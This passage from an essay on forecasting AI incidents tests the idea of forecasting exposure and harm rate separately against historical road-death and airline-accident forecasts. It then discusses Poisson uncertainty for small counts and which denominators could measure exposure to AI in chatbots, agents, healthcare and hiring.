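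**Components that are easier to forecast than the total.** Exposure may well be easier to forecast than the number of incidents, because the number of people using AI probably grows more smoothly. The harm rate is more doubtful, because forecasters usually calculate it by dividing the incident count by exposure, so chance variation in the count carries over into the rate. If incidents happen independently, chance alone typically moves a yearly total of 362 by about 5%, and a category with 12 entries by about 29%.

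For variation around the trend, measured in logs:

**variance (harm rate) = variance (count) + variance (exposure) − 2 × covariance (count, exposure)**

The harm rate is steadier than the count only if the covariance between exposure and the count is more than half the variance of exposure. When use is 1% above its trend, incidents must average more than 0.5% above theirs. If unexpected changes in the count come mostly from journalists' and editors' decisions, the harm rate will vary at least as much as the count. The forecaster then needs outside evidence about how harm per use will change, such as a safeguard that developers are about to introduce.

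The early trial period that Armstrong and the other researchers used is hardly possible with yearly AI data, because their shortest series had 16 years of data and the AI Incident Database opened in 2020. MacGregor and Armstrong's comparison of spreads is more practical. One group of forecasters could predict next year's count directly while another predicted the growth of each factor, to see which method gave more consistent results. Consistency can mislead, as it did with car accidents. Forecasters who all extend the same recent trend will agree even if that trend is about to end.

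## How well has traffic times risk predicted road deaths?

Road safety researchers have long data series, which AI forecasters lack. Several countries have recorded both road deaths and distance driven since about 1950, so a researcher can use only the data up to 1970 to forecast deaths as traffic times deaths per kilometre, then compare the forecast with the actual deaths. Many such forecasts correctly showed deaths peaking and then falling, but they were much less accurate about the date of the peak and the number of deaths.

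### An S-curve times a falling death rate

The best-known model comes from Siem Oppe, of the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. In *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries* (1991), Oppe used the same basic curves as Koornstra did later, a logistic S-curve for traffic and a constant yearly percentage fall in deaths per vehicle kilometre:

**deaths = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − m))) × R · e^(−ct)**

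Here *M* is the ceiling on traffic, *m* is the year traffic reaches half that ceiling, and *a* is the early growth rate of traffic. *R* is the initial death rate, and *c* is the rate at which it declines.

Koornstra and Oppe (1992), in *Predictions of road safety in industrialized countries and Eastern Europe*, report that *c* tends to be about half of *a*. At that ratio, deaths peak when traffic reaches half its ceiling, which is also when yearly traffic growth, measured in kilometres, is largest. Oppe dated that point to just after 1970 in all six countries, about when road deaths peaked in much of the rich world.

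If Oppe was right that the fall in deaths needed no special explanation, no government can take credit for the peak. By the same logic, a future fall in AI incidents would be no evidence that regulation had worked. Hauer (2010) took a similar view to Oppe's in a white paper on American highway safety, which Brüde and Elvik quote, writing that the rise and fall of road deaths in France and other rich countries "most likely has nothing to do with any action or initiative".

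Unlike constant growth rates, Oppe's curves can produce a peak, because growth in traffic slows down. They also matched the history of road deaths well, but Oppe had fitted them to years on both sides of the peak, so any curve that followed the data closely would include it. As Brüde and Elvik point out, a good fit of this kind can't show that the peak was predictable. In most of the countries, deaths grew faster than the curve just before the peak, rose above the curve's maximum, and then fell faster than the curve. We would expect this pattern of errors if the trends themselves changed around 1970.

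### Forecasting the peak from earlier years only

Brüde and Elvik therefore fitted trends only to the years up to the peak, in six countries with good traffic data. They tried several simple curves for the yearly percentage growth in traffic and generally kept the best-fitting one, unless it gave absurd forecasts. They modelled the death rate as falling by a constant percentage each year. Then they extended both trends to about 2012 and multiplied them.

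| Country | Years fitted | Predicted peak | Actual peak | Yearly fall in death rate, before peak | After peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1950–1966 | 1966 | 1966 (1,313 deaths) | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Denmark | 1950–1971 | 1970 | 1971 (1,213) | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Norway | 1952–1970 | 1985 (611) | 1970 (560) | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Netherlands | 1948–1972 | 1997 (3,888) | 1972 (3,264) | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Great Britain | 1949–1966 | none | 1966 (7,985) | 4.3% | 5.3% |
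| United States | 1948–1972 | none | 1972 (55,600) | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The forecasts for Sweden and Denmark put the peak in road deaths within a year of the actual peak. The forecast for Norway is 15 years late, and the one for the Netherlands is 25 years late. For Britain and the United States, the old trends implied that deaths would keep rising indefinitely.

Much of the difficulty was in predicting traffic. In the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, the fitted curves explained 9% or less of the variation in traffic growth, while a constant percentage fall explained 81% to 97% of the variation in the death rate. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because yearly growth is always noisier than a level. Still, it suggests that exposure may not be easier to forecast than the harm rate.

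In the United States, traffic growth had to slow and the death rate had to fall faster before road deaths could decline. Traffic grew by 4.9% a year up to 1972 and by 2.2% a year over the next forty years. The death rate fell by 1.9% a year in the first period and by 3.3% a year in the second. Deaths would have kept rising if only one of these trends had changed, though only slightly if that had been the slowdown in traffic growth.

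The Swedish forecast had the correct peak year but gave 134 deaths for 2012, when 286 people died. The Norwegian forecast for 2013 had two large errors that partly cancelled. Forecast traffic was 30.8 billion vehicle kilometres, but Norwegians drove 42.5 billion. The forecast death rate, worked out from the published data, was about three times the real one. The resulting number of deaths was a little over twice the true number, and the error would have been larger with a perfect traffic forecast.

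Brüde and Elvik did not compare their forecasts with a direct extrapolation of deaths, but their data allow a rough comparison. Norwegian road deaths grew by 7.3% a year from 1952 to 1970. Had that growth continued, there would have been about 1,130 deaths in 1980, but there were 362. The split forecast, which multiplies traffic by risk, never goes above 611. A more careful direct forecaster might have noticed that growth in deaths had halved between the 1950s and the 1960s. If it had halved again, deaths would have reached about 700 in 1980, which is much closer to the split forecast. So most of the split forecast's advantage here came from letting growth slow down, which a forecaster can do without separate traffic data. The traffic data do give a reason for the slowdown, and they allow the forecast to show deaths falling rather than just levelling off.

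The fitting period for all six forecasts ended in the peak year. A real forecaster would not have had this advantage, because nobody could identify the peak until later.

### Why the death rate changed pace

The death rate fell faster after the peak in four of the six countries. Brüde and Elvik think policy was probably a major reason. Britain introduced a blood alcohol limit in 1967. After the oil crisis of 1973–74, Denmark brought in speed limits and the United States set a national limit of 55 miles per hour. Brüde and Elvik don't try to measure how much these policies contributed, and doubt that anyone could do so rigorously.

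Sweden fits this explanation badly. Its switch to driving on the right in 1967 spurred road safety policy, yet the death rate then fell more slowly than before. In Denmark, the difference in the rate of decline is small enough to be due to chance. Data from the six countries are enough to reject Oppe's view that stable trends made the peak inevitable, but they don't show what changed the trends. This matters to forecasters because past data on traffic or risk won't reflect a policy that nobody has yet adopted.

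The faster fall did not last everywhere. The Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE, found in *Road Safety* (2014) that death rates in 21 countries fell quickly from the 1960s and then tended to level out in the last decade studied. A rate that falls by a constant percentage each year also flattens on an ordinary graph, so levelling out is not by itself evidence against Oppe's curve. But BITRE gives a reason to expect a real slowdown. More than 90% of people in cars were already wearing seat belts, so there was little left to gain from persuading the rest. An AI safeguard that already covers nearly every user would have the same limit.

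The decline in European road deaths also appears to have slowed in later years. The European Union set out to halve road deaths between 2010 and 2020 (Decae and Goldenbeld, 2021, *Road safety targets*). Deaths were close to the target path until 2014, then stayed between about 22,500 and 23,400 for five years.

### Two forecasts published in advance

Tests like Brüde and Elvik's reconstruct what people might have forecast. Oppe and his SWOV colleague Koornstra also published real forecasts, using a more elaborate model that added long waves around both curves. For the United States since 1949, the fitted model stayed within 5% of actual mileage and 8% of actual deaths. They thought it would therefore probably be reliable for the next decade.

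In 1992, researchers applied the traffic-times-risk model to Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, where about 12,000 people a year were dying on the roads. The car boom in these countries was too recent to show where ownership would level off, so they assumed West Germany's limit of one car for every 1.4 people. The model predicted that deaths would rise to about 25,000 a year around 2003 and then fall to about 5,000 by 2025, though the researchers warned that the 2025 figure was far from reliable.

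The doubling did not happen. Eurostat figures in ERF's *Road accidents involving personal injury by country, 2000-2020*, a compilation by a European road industry federation, add up to 5,925 deaths for these countries in 2011. The total fell below 5,000 in 2013, twelve years earlier than forecast. The long waves may have been part of the problem. Their length was 20 years in the United States, 36 in Japan and about 40 in Eastern Europe, and a curve that flexible can fit forty years of data closely without being much use for predicting the next ten.

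SWOV also made a forecast for Poland in 1994, with a high and a low version of each factor. Koornstra (1996), in *Prognostic analysis of road safety in Poland*, checked it against the next two years:

| Poland | Forecast for 1994 | Actual 1994 | Forecast for 1995 | Actual 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (millions) | 7.30 to 7.79 | 7.15 | 7.93 to 8.77 | 7.50 |
| Deaths per thousand cars | 0.868 to 0.924 | 0.943 | 0.763 to 0.845 | 0.953 |

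Every forecast of cars was too high and every forecast of the death rate was too low. If we multiply the high forecast of each factor by the low forecast of the other and average the two results, we get about 6,750 deaths for 1994, when 6,744 people died. For 1995, the same calculation is 6% too low. Someone who checked only the number of deaths would have thought the model was working well and missed the consistent errors in both factors.

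Koornstra then updated the forecast, again with two versions of each factor. Raising the ceiling on cars from 13 million to 22 million made little difference to the deaths forecast for 2010, but changing the risk curve made a difference of about 5,000. The forecast was 2,400 to 2,800 deaths if deaths were proportional to the number of cars, and 7,400 to 7,850 if they were proportional to roughly its square root. Both versions fitted 43 years of Polish data about equally well. The actual number in 2011 was 4,189, between the two ranges and far from both.

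### The latent risk model and a rule for when to split

More recent work mostly gives up on fixed curves. The latent risk model treats true exposure and true risk as hidden quantities that drift over time, and estimates both together from noisy data. In logarithms, it has two equations for what statisticians observe:

**log measured exposure = log exposure + noise**

**log recorded deaths = log exposure + log risk + noise**

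Each hidden quantity has a level and a slope. Every year the level moves by the slope plus a random shock, and the slope can shift a little too. If the data show no sign that a level or slope varies at random, the researcher can remove its random variation, which turns that part of the model into a straight trend. The researcher can also add a one-off jump for a known event, such as a new law.

The drifting slope lets the forecast respond to recent changes without assuming an S-curve or a ceiling. The model also gives a range around its forecast, which widens as the shocks accumulate. But it assumes recent trends will continue, so it cannot predict a turning point that depends on something new.

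DaCoTA, a road safety project part-funded by the European Commission, used this latent risk model with a rule for deciding when to split deaths into exposure and risk. The researcher first checks whether the exposure data make sense and whether real events can explain any sudden jumps. The researcher then fits a model in which exposure and deaths each have their own trend, but their random shocks may be correlated. If the shocks are correlated, the researcher uses the latent risk model. Otherwise, the researcher drops exposure and forecasts deaths directly from a trend whose level and slope can change over time.

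Deaths equal exposure times risk by definition, so the test examines whether a particular measure of exposure contains useful information about deaths. In Greece the only measure was the number of registered vehicles, which is a poor guide to how much people drive, and it showed no relation to deaths. Hungary had better data, on passenger kilometres, but these were unrelated to deaths too. Someone forecasting AI incidents with only a count of registered chatbot accounts might well have the same problem as in Greece.

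Dupont, Commandeur and colleagues (2014), in *Latent risk and trend models for the evolution of annual fatality numbers*, applied the rule to 30 European countries, but they also used the split model without a significant relation between exposure and deaths if it forecast better than the direct model. This exception is sensible because the test can easily miss a real relation when the series is short. Relying on the test alone would then tend to lead to direct forecasts whether or not exposure matters.

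### Five countries' forecasts and what happened

Antoniou, Papadimitriou and Yannis, in *Road safety forecasts in five European countries using structural time-series models*, applied DaCoTA's rule to data up to 2009 or 2010. Only Switzerland showed a strong link between exposure and deaths. The evidence of a link in Norway and Cyprus was not statistically significant, but they could not confidently rule one out, and they still forecast exposure and risk separately for both countries. They forecast deaths directly for Greece and Hungary.

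The 2012 outcomes in the table are theirs. Later outcomes for Cyprus, Greece and Hungary come from ERF, and those for Norway and Switzerland come from Decae and Goldenbeld, with the 2019 figures calculated from the reported percentage changes. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Country | Method | Forecast for 2012 | Actual 2012 | Forecast for 2020 | Actual 2019 | Actual 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
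| Switzerland | Split | 304 (271–342) | 339 | 216 (167–278) | 187 | 227 |
| Norway | Split | 192 (144–255) | 145 | 132 (53–333) | 108 | 96 |
| Cyprus | Split | 49 (37–65) | 51 | 37 (25–52) | 52 | 48 |
| Greece | Direct | 1,211 (1,029–1,426) | 1,027 | 898 (585–1,379) | 688 | 584 |
| Hungary | Direct | 757 (677–846) | 606 | 555 (472–653) | 602 | 460 |

From 2010 to 2012, six of the seven outcomes for the split models fell inside the 95% interval, compared with only one of the four for the direct models.

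This comparison unfairly favors splitting because Antoniou and colleagues did not score both methods on the same country. They used direct models for countries where exposure data were poor or unrelated to deaths, and these countries were also difficult to forecast for other reasons. Greece was in a deep economic crisis. In Hungary, the relationship between traffic and deaths had changed so much that they discarded all data from before 1993. They then fitted a rigid trend to the rest, which forecast 787 deaths for 2011 although there had been only 740 the year before. A direct model that started from the latest count would have avoided most of that error.

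The split models also scored well partly because some of their intervals were wide. Norway's upper limit for 2012 was 77% above its lower limit, compared with 25% for Hungary. The methods differed less in the size of their errors, which averaged 13% for the split forecasts and 19% for the direct ones. Norway's forecast for 2012 was 32% too high, a bigger error than any in Greece or Hungary.

The forecasts for 2020 provide a longer test, but the pandemic disrupted it, so comparing them with 2019 outcomes is probably better. All five 2019 outcomes fall within the 2020 intervals, with Cyprus exactly on the upper limit. The split forecasts are off by 22% on average and the direct ones by 19%. Against 2020 outcomes, the split forecasts are again off by 22%, but the direct ones are off by 37%, and the outcomes for both directly forecast countries fall just below their intervals (Greece by a single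 death). Five countries are too few to show which method is better, particularly when the ranking depends on the year.

In every country except Cyprus, the forecasts by Antoniou and colleagues came closer to the 2019 outcome than assuming that deaths would stay at the last available count. But some of the accuracy was accidental. Hungary's forecast was 25% too high for 2012 but 8% too low for 2019, because deaths fell sharply at first and then hardly changed for seven years. Switzerland's forecast was very close for 2020 only because deaths rose by 21% that year. According to the European Commission (2022), Switzerland had 22 road deaths per million people in 2019, 26 in 2020 and 23 in 2021.

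Norway's interval for 2020 runs from 53 to 333 deaths. The country had 212 in 2009, so the interval allows for deaths to fall by three quarters or rise by more than half. Antoniou and colleagues recalculated the forecast and got 196 deaths with traffic one standard deviation higher and 89 with it one standard deviation lower. If errors in traffic and risk are unrelated, traffic accounts for about 70% of the variance in Norway's forecast and about a quarter in Switzerland's.

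This breakdown, which a direct forecast doesn't allow, shows a forecaster where better data would help. It also shows that the model's traffic range for 2020 was oddly wide, from 20 billion to 61 billion vehicle kilometres, even though Norwegian traffic had grown steadily for decades. The central forecast was 42 billion, but Brüde and Elvik put traffic at 42.5 billion by 2013. Traffic therefore grew faster than forecast while deaths were lower than forecast, as in the test that started from 1970.

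### When traffic or driving changes suddenly

Shocks are hard to forecast by any method, and they can change traffic and risk by different amounts. In the United States, the 1973–74 oil crisis changed risk far more than traffic. Deaths fell 16%, from 55,096 in 1973 to 46,049 in 1974, while vehicle miles fell only 2.5%. The new speed limit and the higher price of petrol reduced deaths per mile by 14%. A forecaster who knew the 1974 mileage in advance would still have missed most of the drop in deaths.

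American road deaths fell again from 43,510 in 2005 to 32,479 in 2011, a period that includes the recession. Vehicle miles were only 1.4% lower in 2011, so traffic seems to explain little of the fall itself, but it explains much more of the error in a forecast. From 1995 to 2005, mileage grew by 2.1% a year and the death rate fell by 1.7% a year. Extending both trends to 2011 gives 13% more traffic than in 2005 and 44,600 deaths, the same as extending the trend in deaths directly. Combining the true mileage for 2011 with the old trend in the death rate gives 38,700 deaths. Knowing the mileage would therefore have removed about half of the error, because traffic had stopped growing.

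Both errors were in the same direction, which made the error in the total larger. This may be typical of recessions. BITRE's models include unemployment as an influence on the death rate, separately from the economy's effect on how much people drive. If so, a split forecast that treats errors in the two factors as unrelated will have too narrow a range.

During the pandemic, traffic and risk moved in opposite directions. According to NRSO (2021), a Greek road safety observatory, about 18,800 people died on EU roads in 2020, 17% fewer than in 2019, but traffic fell by a larger percentage. Deaths per kilometre therefore rose. In the United States, even total deaths spiked, according to preliminary data mentioned in WDM's *EU road deaths fall to all-time low* (2021), a road company's news report whose full title refers to evidence that people were taking more risks.

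Suppose, as a round number, that EU traffic fell by a quarter in 2020. A forecaster who knew this and assumed an unchanged death rate per kilometre would have predicted 10% too few deaths. One who repeated the 2019 count would have predicted 20% too many. Good information on exposure could therefore have halved the error, even though the drivers who stayed on the road were less safe per kilometre than the usual mix.

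## What do airline accident rates add?

The road forecasts let both traffic and risk change over time, but the best-known aviation forecast changed only the traffic. In the 1990s, American officials warned that an airliner would soon crash almost every week, because the number of flights was growing and the accident rate did not seem to be falling. The number of flights did grow, but crashes became much rarer.

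### A crash a week

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) is the usual source for Boeing's projection that, unless the global accident rate came down, by 2015 "an airliner will crash somewhere in the world almost weekly".

The commission gives no calculation, but ten months later a second commission, created by Congress, published one. Flight Safety Foundation's *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998) reprints it. Airline jets made 16.3 million flights in 1997, and the commission expected more than 25 million by 2010. At the accident rate of the time, that many flights would mean a large-jet accident every seven to ten days.

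These accidents are hull losses, in which the aircraft is destroyed or not worth repairing, though everyone on board may survive. One every seven to ten days equals 1.5 to 2.1 per million flights. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992), by a Boeing engineer, gives a similar recent rate of 1.5 to 2.0. If flights kept growing at the same pace until 2015, there would be 44 to 59 hull losses that year, or about one a week.

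Earlier Boeing projections were lower. Weener assumed the rate would keep falling slowly but still thought there could be five more accidents a year by 2005. Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reports a Boeing projection of 20 to 25 fatal hull losses a year by 2005, up from about 13 in the 1980s.

In 2015, crashes of Western-built commercial jets killed 16 people, all of them on the ground, according to Boeing data in Werfelman (2016), *On-Board Fatalities Plummet*. Boeing leaves out deliberate acts, so the count excludes the Germanwings crash and the bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt. For 2016 to 2025, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 81 hull losses, about one every six weeks, of which 24 were fatal.

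Nearly all of the error was in the accident rate. Extending the second commission's traffic growth to 2025 gives 41 million flights, 24% more than the actual 33.1 million. At the assumed rate of 1.5 hull losses per million flights, airlines would have lost 50 aircraft on the actual traffic. They lost six, or seven with Air India Flight 171, which Boeing omits because its cause has not yet been determined. The assumed rate was seven or eight times the actual rate.

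### Was the accident rate really flat?

The second commission called the hull-loss rate "relatively constant" over 30 years, but its worldwide figures ranged from one to three per million flights, so the rate could have fallen a lot.

Airclaims, a company that tracked aircraft losses, doubted at the time that hull losses would grow with traffic. Aviation Week's *Airclaims Unconvinced That Hull Losses Will Grow With Traffic* reports that Boeing and American safety agencies expected them to. Learmount reports in Flight International that, by Airclaims' count, hull losses had risen by only about one every five years since 1970. Flights roughly quadrupled between 1967 and 1997, so a constant loss rate would have produced a much steeper rise.

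Airclaims also measured how badly each aircraft was damaged, and found that the rate of destroyed aircraft fell from one per 500,000 flights in 1970 to one per 1.3 million. Hull losses are a poor guide to severity because owners sometimes scrap repairable aircraft. For this reason, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), replaced its hull-loss rates with accident rates.

Deaths per passenger boarding clearly fell over the long series that Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies aviation risk, and Jan Reig Torra published in 2024. The figures below come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, and the last column is calculated from the periods' midpoints.

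| Period | Boardings per death | Yearly fall in risk since previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.1% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7.1% |

Barnett puts the decline in the risk of death per boarding at about 7% a year, which halves the risk every decade. At that pace, total deaths fall as long as boardings grow by less than 7.5% a year.

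A forecaster in 1997 who extended the trend of the previous 20 years would have predicted one death per 4.8 million boardings for 2008–2017, overestimating the risk by 64%. Holding the rate at its 1988–1997 level would have overestimated the risk sixfold. Even a crude trend in the harm rate would therefore have removed most of that error, which came from holding the rate constant rather than from separating it from exposure.

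### A forecast or a warning?

Boeing's projection depended on the accident rate not falling, but the rate fell. Weener wrote that the industry should not accept the projected rise as inevitable. The White House commission used the projection to argue for cutting the fatal accident rate to a fifth within ten years, and the second commission endorsed that goal.

The warning may have helped. According to Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges*, two government reports provided the framework for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government-industry effort. Barnett calculates in *Airlines as Baseball Players* that the risk of death per American flight fell from 1 in 3.6 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 24 million in 2007–09, a drop of 85% that beat the goal of 80%.

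It's hard to say how much of the improvement the warning caused. Governments tend to set up commissions after bad years, and American carriers had 16 fatal accidents and 800 deaths in 1994–96. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway as luck returned to normal. Worldwide risk had also been falling for decades, although it fell faster after the warning than in the decade before.

An AI forecast that holds harm per use at today's level would have the same ambiguity. It is useful for showing how much safer each use must become to keep total harm from rising as use grows. But people who quote the number may leave out the assumption that harm per use stays constant, as often happens with the forecast of one airline crash a week.

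### Miles, flights and boardings

Most of the danger in flying comes at the start and end of a flight. According to Boeing, final approach and landing take up 4% of a typical 90-minute flight but accounted for 48% of fatal accidents in 2016–2025. Cruising takes up 57% of the flight and accounted for 10%. A longer flight mostly adds cruising, so it adds miles and hours without adding much risk.

The choice of unit can therefore reverse a comparison, as with these two invented airlines:

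| | Airline A | Airline B | Safer airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flight | 500 miles | 2,500 miles | |
| Passengers killed in a typical fatal accident | All | One fifth | |
| Fatal accidents per flight | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 3 million | A |
| Fatal accidents per mile | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 7.5 billion | B |
| Deaths per boarding | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 15 million | B |

Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, calls deaths per 100 million passenger miles "a troubled statistic". Rates per hour have the same problem because they also depend on flight length. Weener's totals for the jet age up to the early 1990s imply an average flight of 1.5 hours, while Boeing's figures for 2025 imply 2.4 hours. With a constant risk per flight, this increase would have cut the risk per hour by 37%. Someone forecasting accidents from flying hours would therefore also need to forecast average flight length.

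Fatal accidents per flight don't fully measure passenger risk, because a fatal accident may kill one passenger or all of them. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang give the example of two small airlines that each make 200,000 flights and carry 20 million passengers. One has no deaths and the other has a single death. A passenger group's grading system, which counted fatal accidents per flight, would give the first an A and the second an F.

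Barnett and Wang preferred to weight each accident by the share of passengers killed, then divide the total by the number of flights. They objected to deaths per boarding because a crash into a mountain counts for more when the plane happens to be full. Barnett now favours deaths per boarding, partly because it is easy to understand as a passenger's odds of dying on a flight.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reported in July 2026 that the rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell 60%, from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. Deaths per billion passengers still rose 20%, from 65 to 78, because a single crash killed 260 people.

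Even the number of fatal accidents depends on which organization counts them. ICAO's count fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while IATA's rose from seven to eight. Boeing lists three for 2025. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, IATA also includes charter and cargo flights, and Boeing leaves out propeller aircraft and the Air India crash.

What counts as an accident can also change over time. IATA counts damage as an accident if repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies. This raises the recorded accident rate, just as a rising recording probability would.

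### What a handful of accidents can show

If accidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. In Barnett's example, the average is one fatal accident a year, so any particular year has a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more.

We can also work backwards from a count to the averages that might have produced it. The usual 95% interval leaves out averages so low that a count this high or higher would have at most a 2.5% chance, and averages so high that a count this low or lower would have at most a 2.5% chance.

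| Count in one year | 95% interval for the underlying average |
|---|---|
| 4 (ICAO fatal accidents, 2025) | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 8 (IATA fatal accidents, 2025) | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| 10 (ICAO fatal accidents, 2024) | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 12 (database entries on chatbots and self-harm, 2025) | 6.2 to 21.0 |
| 362 (all AI Incident Database entries for 2025) | 326 to 401 |

The intervals for ICAO's two years overlap widely. If the accident rate had not changed, a gap at least as large as ten versus four would occur about 18% of the time.

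Deaths are even less predictable than accidents because they come in clusters. ICAO counted 72 deaths in 2023, 296 in 2024 and 387 in 2025. If each death were an independent event, chance would typically move a total of 387 by about 5%. Because 260 of those deaths came from one crash, chance typically moves the total by at least 67%. AI harms can cluster too. For example, two database entries account for nearly all the estimated self-harm conversations.

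**When nothing has happened.** A year without accidents doesn't mean the risk is zero. If *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, the 95% upper limit on the risk per flight is about 3 ÷ *n*. This "rule of three" comes from asking which risk *p* would leave a 5% chance of no accidents:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

American Airlines had no passenger deaths in 7.2 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996, according to Barnett and Wang. By the rule of three, its fatal accident rate could still have been as high as 1 in 2.4 million, which is worse than the average of 1 in 3 million for the large airlines they studied. TWA had no deaths in 2.7 million flights, but an average airline would have had a 40% chance of the same result. TWA's count also leaves out Flight 800, which exploded on its way to Paris in 1996, because it covers only domestic flights.

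A bad safety record can also be due to chance. USAir's death risk per flight was about a fifth of its rivals' in the decade before 1987, then about five times theirs in 1987–1996. Barnett and Wang found no statistically significant evidence that any of the airlines was safer than the others.

**Confirming that a rate has fallen.** Suppose an analyst compares two periods with equal traffic, before and after the accident rate falls by a factor of *r*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the first period needs roughly this many accidents:

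**(1 + r) × (2.8 ÷ ln r)²**

Confirming that the accident rate has halved takes 49 accidents in the period before the change. IATA counts an average of six fatal accidents a year, so an industry starting from that level would need about eight years of data before the change and eight after it. An industry starting with one accident a year would need 49 years on each side. A larger fall is easier to confirm. The fivefold cut that the White House commission wanted needs only about 18 accidents in the first period, or between three and four years at the American rate of the mid-1990s.

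IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a 38% fall in the rate. The later figure is based on about 31 accidents. If traffic was similar in the earlier period, the 95% interval for the fall is about 2% to 60%.

In an AI incident category with 12 recorded incidents a year, confirming a halving would take about four years of data before it and four years after. The full database has enough entries to show a halving within months, if the probability of an incident being recorded stayed the same.

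Barnett and three MIT students tried to make up for the shortage of fatal accidents by using about 5,000 incidents and accidents in American aviation from 1994 to 2008. They scored each event by the average share of passengers killed in very similar events. In an example with made-up figures, each serious near-collision on a runway counts as 1% of a crash that kills everyone aboard, so seven count as 7%.

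In 1999, the actual risk of death was 1 in 129 million flights, a very lucky result, while the adjusted risk was 1 in 5.8 million. In 2007, no passengers died, but the adjusted risk was 1 in 14.8 million. The method takes a lot of judgement, particularly in deciding which events are similar.

Incident counts alone would have been a misleading measure of the risk of death in air travel. Barnett and Wang report that between the early 1970s and mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on major American airlines, while the risk of death fell by two thirds. From 1990 to early 1996, the airlines with more non-fatal accidents tended to have a slightly lower risk of death. Near harms in an AI database would need to be weighted using evidence on how often each kind ends in real harm.

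## How can exposure to AI be measured and projected?

AI forecasters have more units of exposure to choose from than aviation analysts do, and much worse data. Aviation analysts disagree about whether to divide accidents by flights, hours or passengers, but they have good counts of all three.

| Unit | What it captures | Who holds the data | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People who could be affected | AI companies, survey firms | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
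| Conversations or messages | Occasions for a bad answer | AI companies | Dangerous advice, invented legal citations |
| Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) | Volume of text processed | AI and cloud companies | None directly |
| Agent tasks or actions | Occasions for a system to do damage itself | AI companies and their business customers | Deleted files, unauthorised purchases |
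| Automated decisions | People whom a system has judged | Employers, hospitals, software vendors | Discrimination, misdiagnosis |
| Copies of synthetic media | Fakes in circulation | Makers of image and voice generators, social platforms | Sexual deepfakes, voice-clone fraud |

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. AI companies often announce how many users they have, but publish very little about how many actions their systems take, how many decisions they make or how many copies are running. The easiest figures to find are therefore often the least closely related to harm.

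Mengesha and colleagues choose the unit of exposure by filling in a template: among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? The opportunity for harm is the exposure. They prefer to measure exposure directly, then to combine partial sources, then to use expert estimates. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

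### The denominator problem

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, the management professor Michael Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Santoro came to this view while advising a project run by the organisations behind Mengesha and colleagues' framework, so the two works aren't independent. Santoro makes one exception, for driverless cars, because companies and regulators record the miles they drive.

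Healthcare is the hardest case, and Santoro gives three possible denominators for it. Suppose that AI is active during 1,000 patient encounters and that six patients come to harm. The system produces 200 outputs per encounter, and clinicians respond to three of them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Denominator | Count | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of the model | 200,000 | 3 per 100,000 |
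| Recommendations to which a clinician responds | 3,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI active | 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 |

Counting outputs covers everything the system does, but most outputs are produced in the background, and hospital records don't show which output affected which patient's outcome. If the hospital doubled the number of background alerts that nobody reads, harm per output would fall without any patient being safer.

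Counting the decisions in which a clinician responds to the system measures exposure closer to the moment when AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't flag these decisions, though better logging could fix that. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. Santoro adds that even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't prove that AI caused the harm. Proving that would take a comparison with patients treated without AI.

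In hiring, the available adoption figures are nearly useless for measuring exposure. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and that over 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for first-cut decisions. Nobody knows how many individual decisions AI affects, because employers needn't disclose them and vendors don't report them. A forecaster who measured exposure by the number of adopting companies would also conclude that it had almost stopped growing, since 99% can't rise much, even if those companies started screening ten times as many applicants.

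Without a denominator, an incident count can't show how dangerous AI is, and Santoro calls it "uninterpretable." But a forecast that splits incidents into exposure and harm rate needs only the growth in exposure. One hiring vendor's yearly total of screened applications would be enough if the vendor's share of all AI-screened applications stayed constant, though that would be hard to check.

### Total use and use that can do harm

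Most use of AI creates no opportunity for the harm in question. A forecaster of chatbot-related self-harm doesn't need to know how many people asked for recipes. The relevant exposure is

**relevant use = total use × share of use that creates the opportunity**

so its growth is the growth in total use multiplied by the growth in the share.

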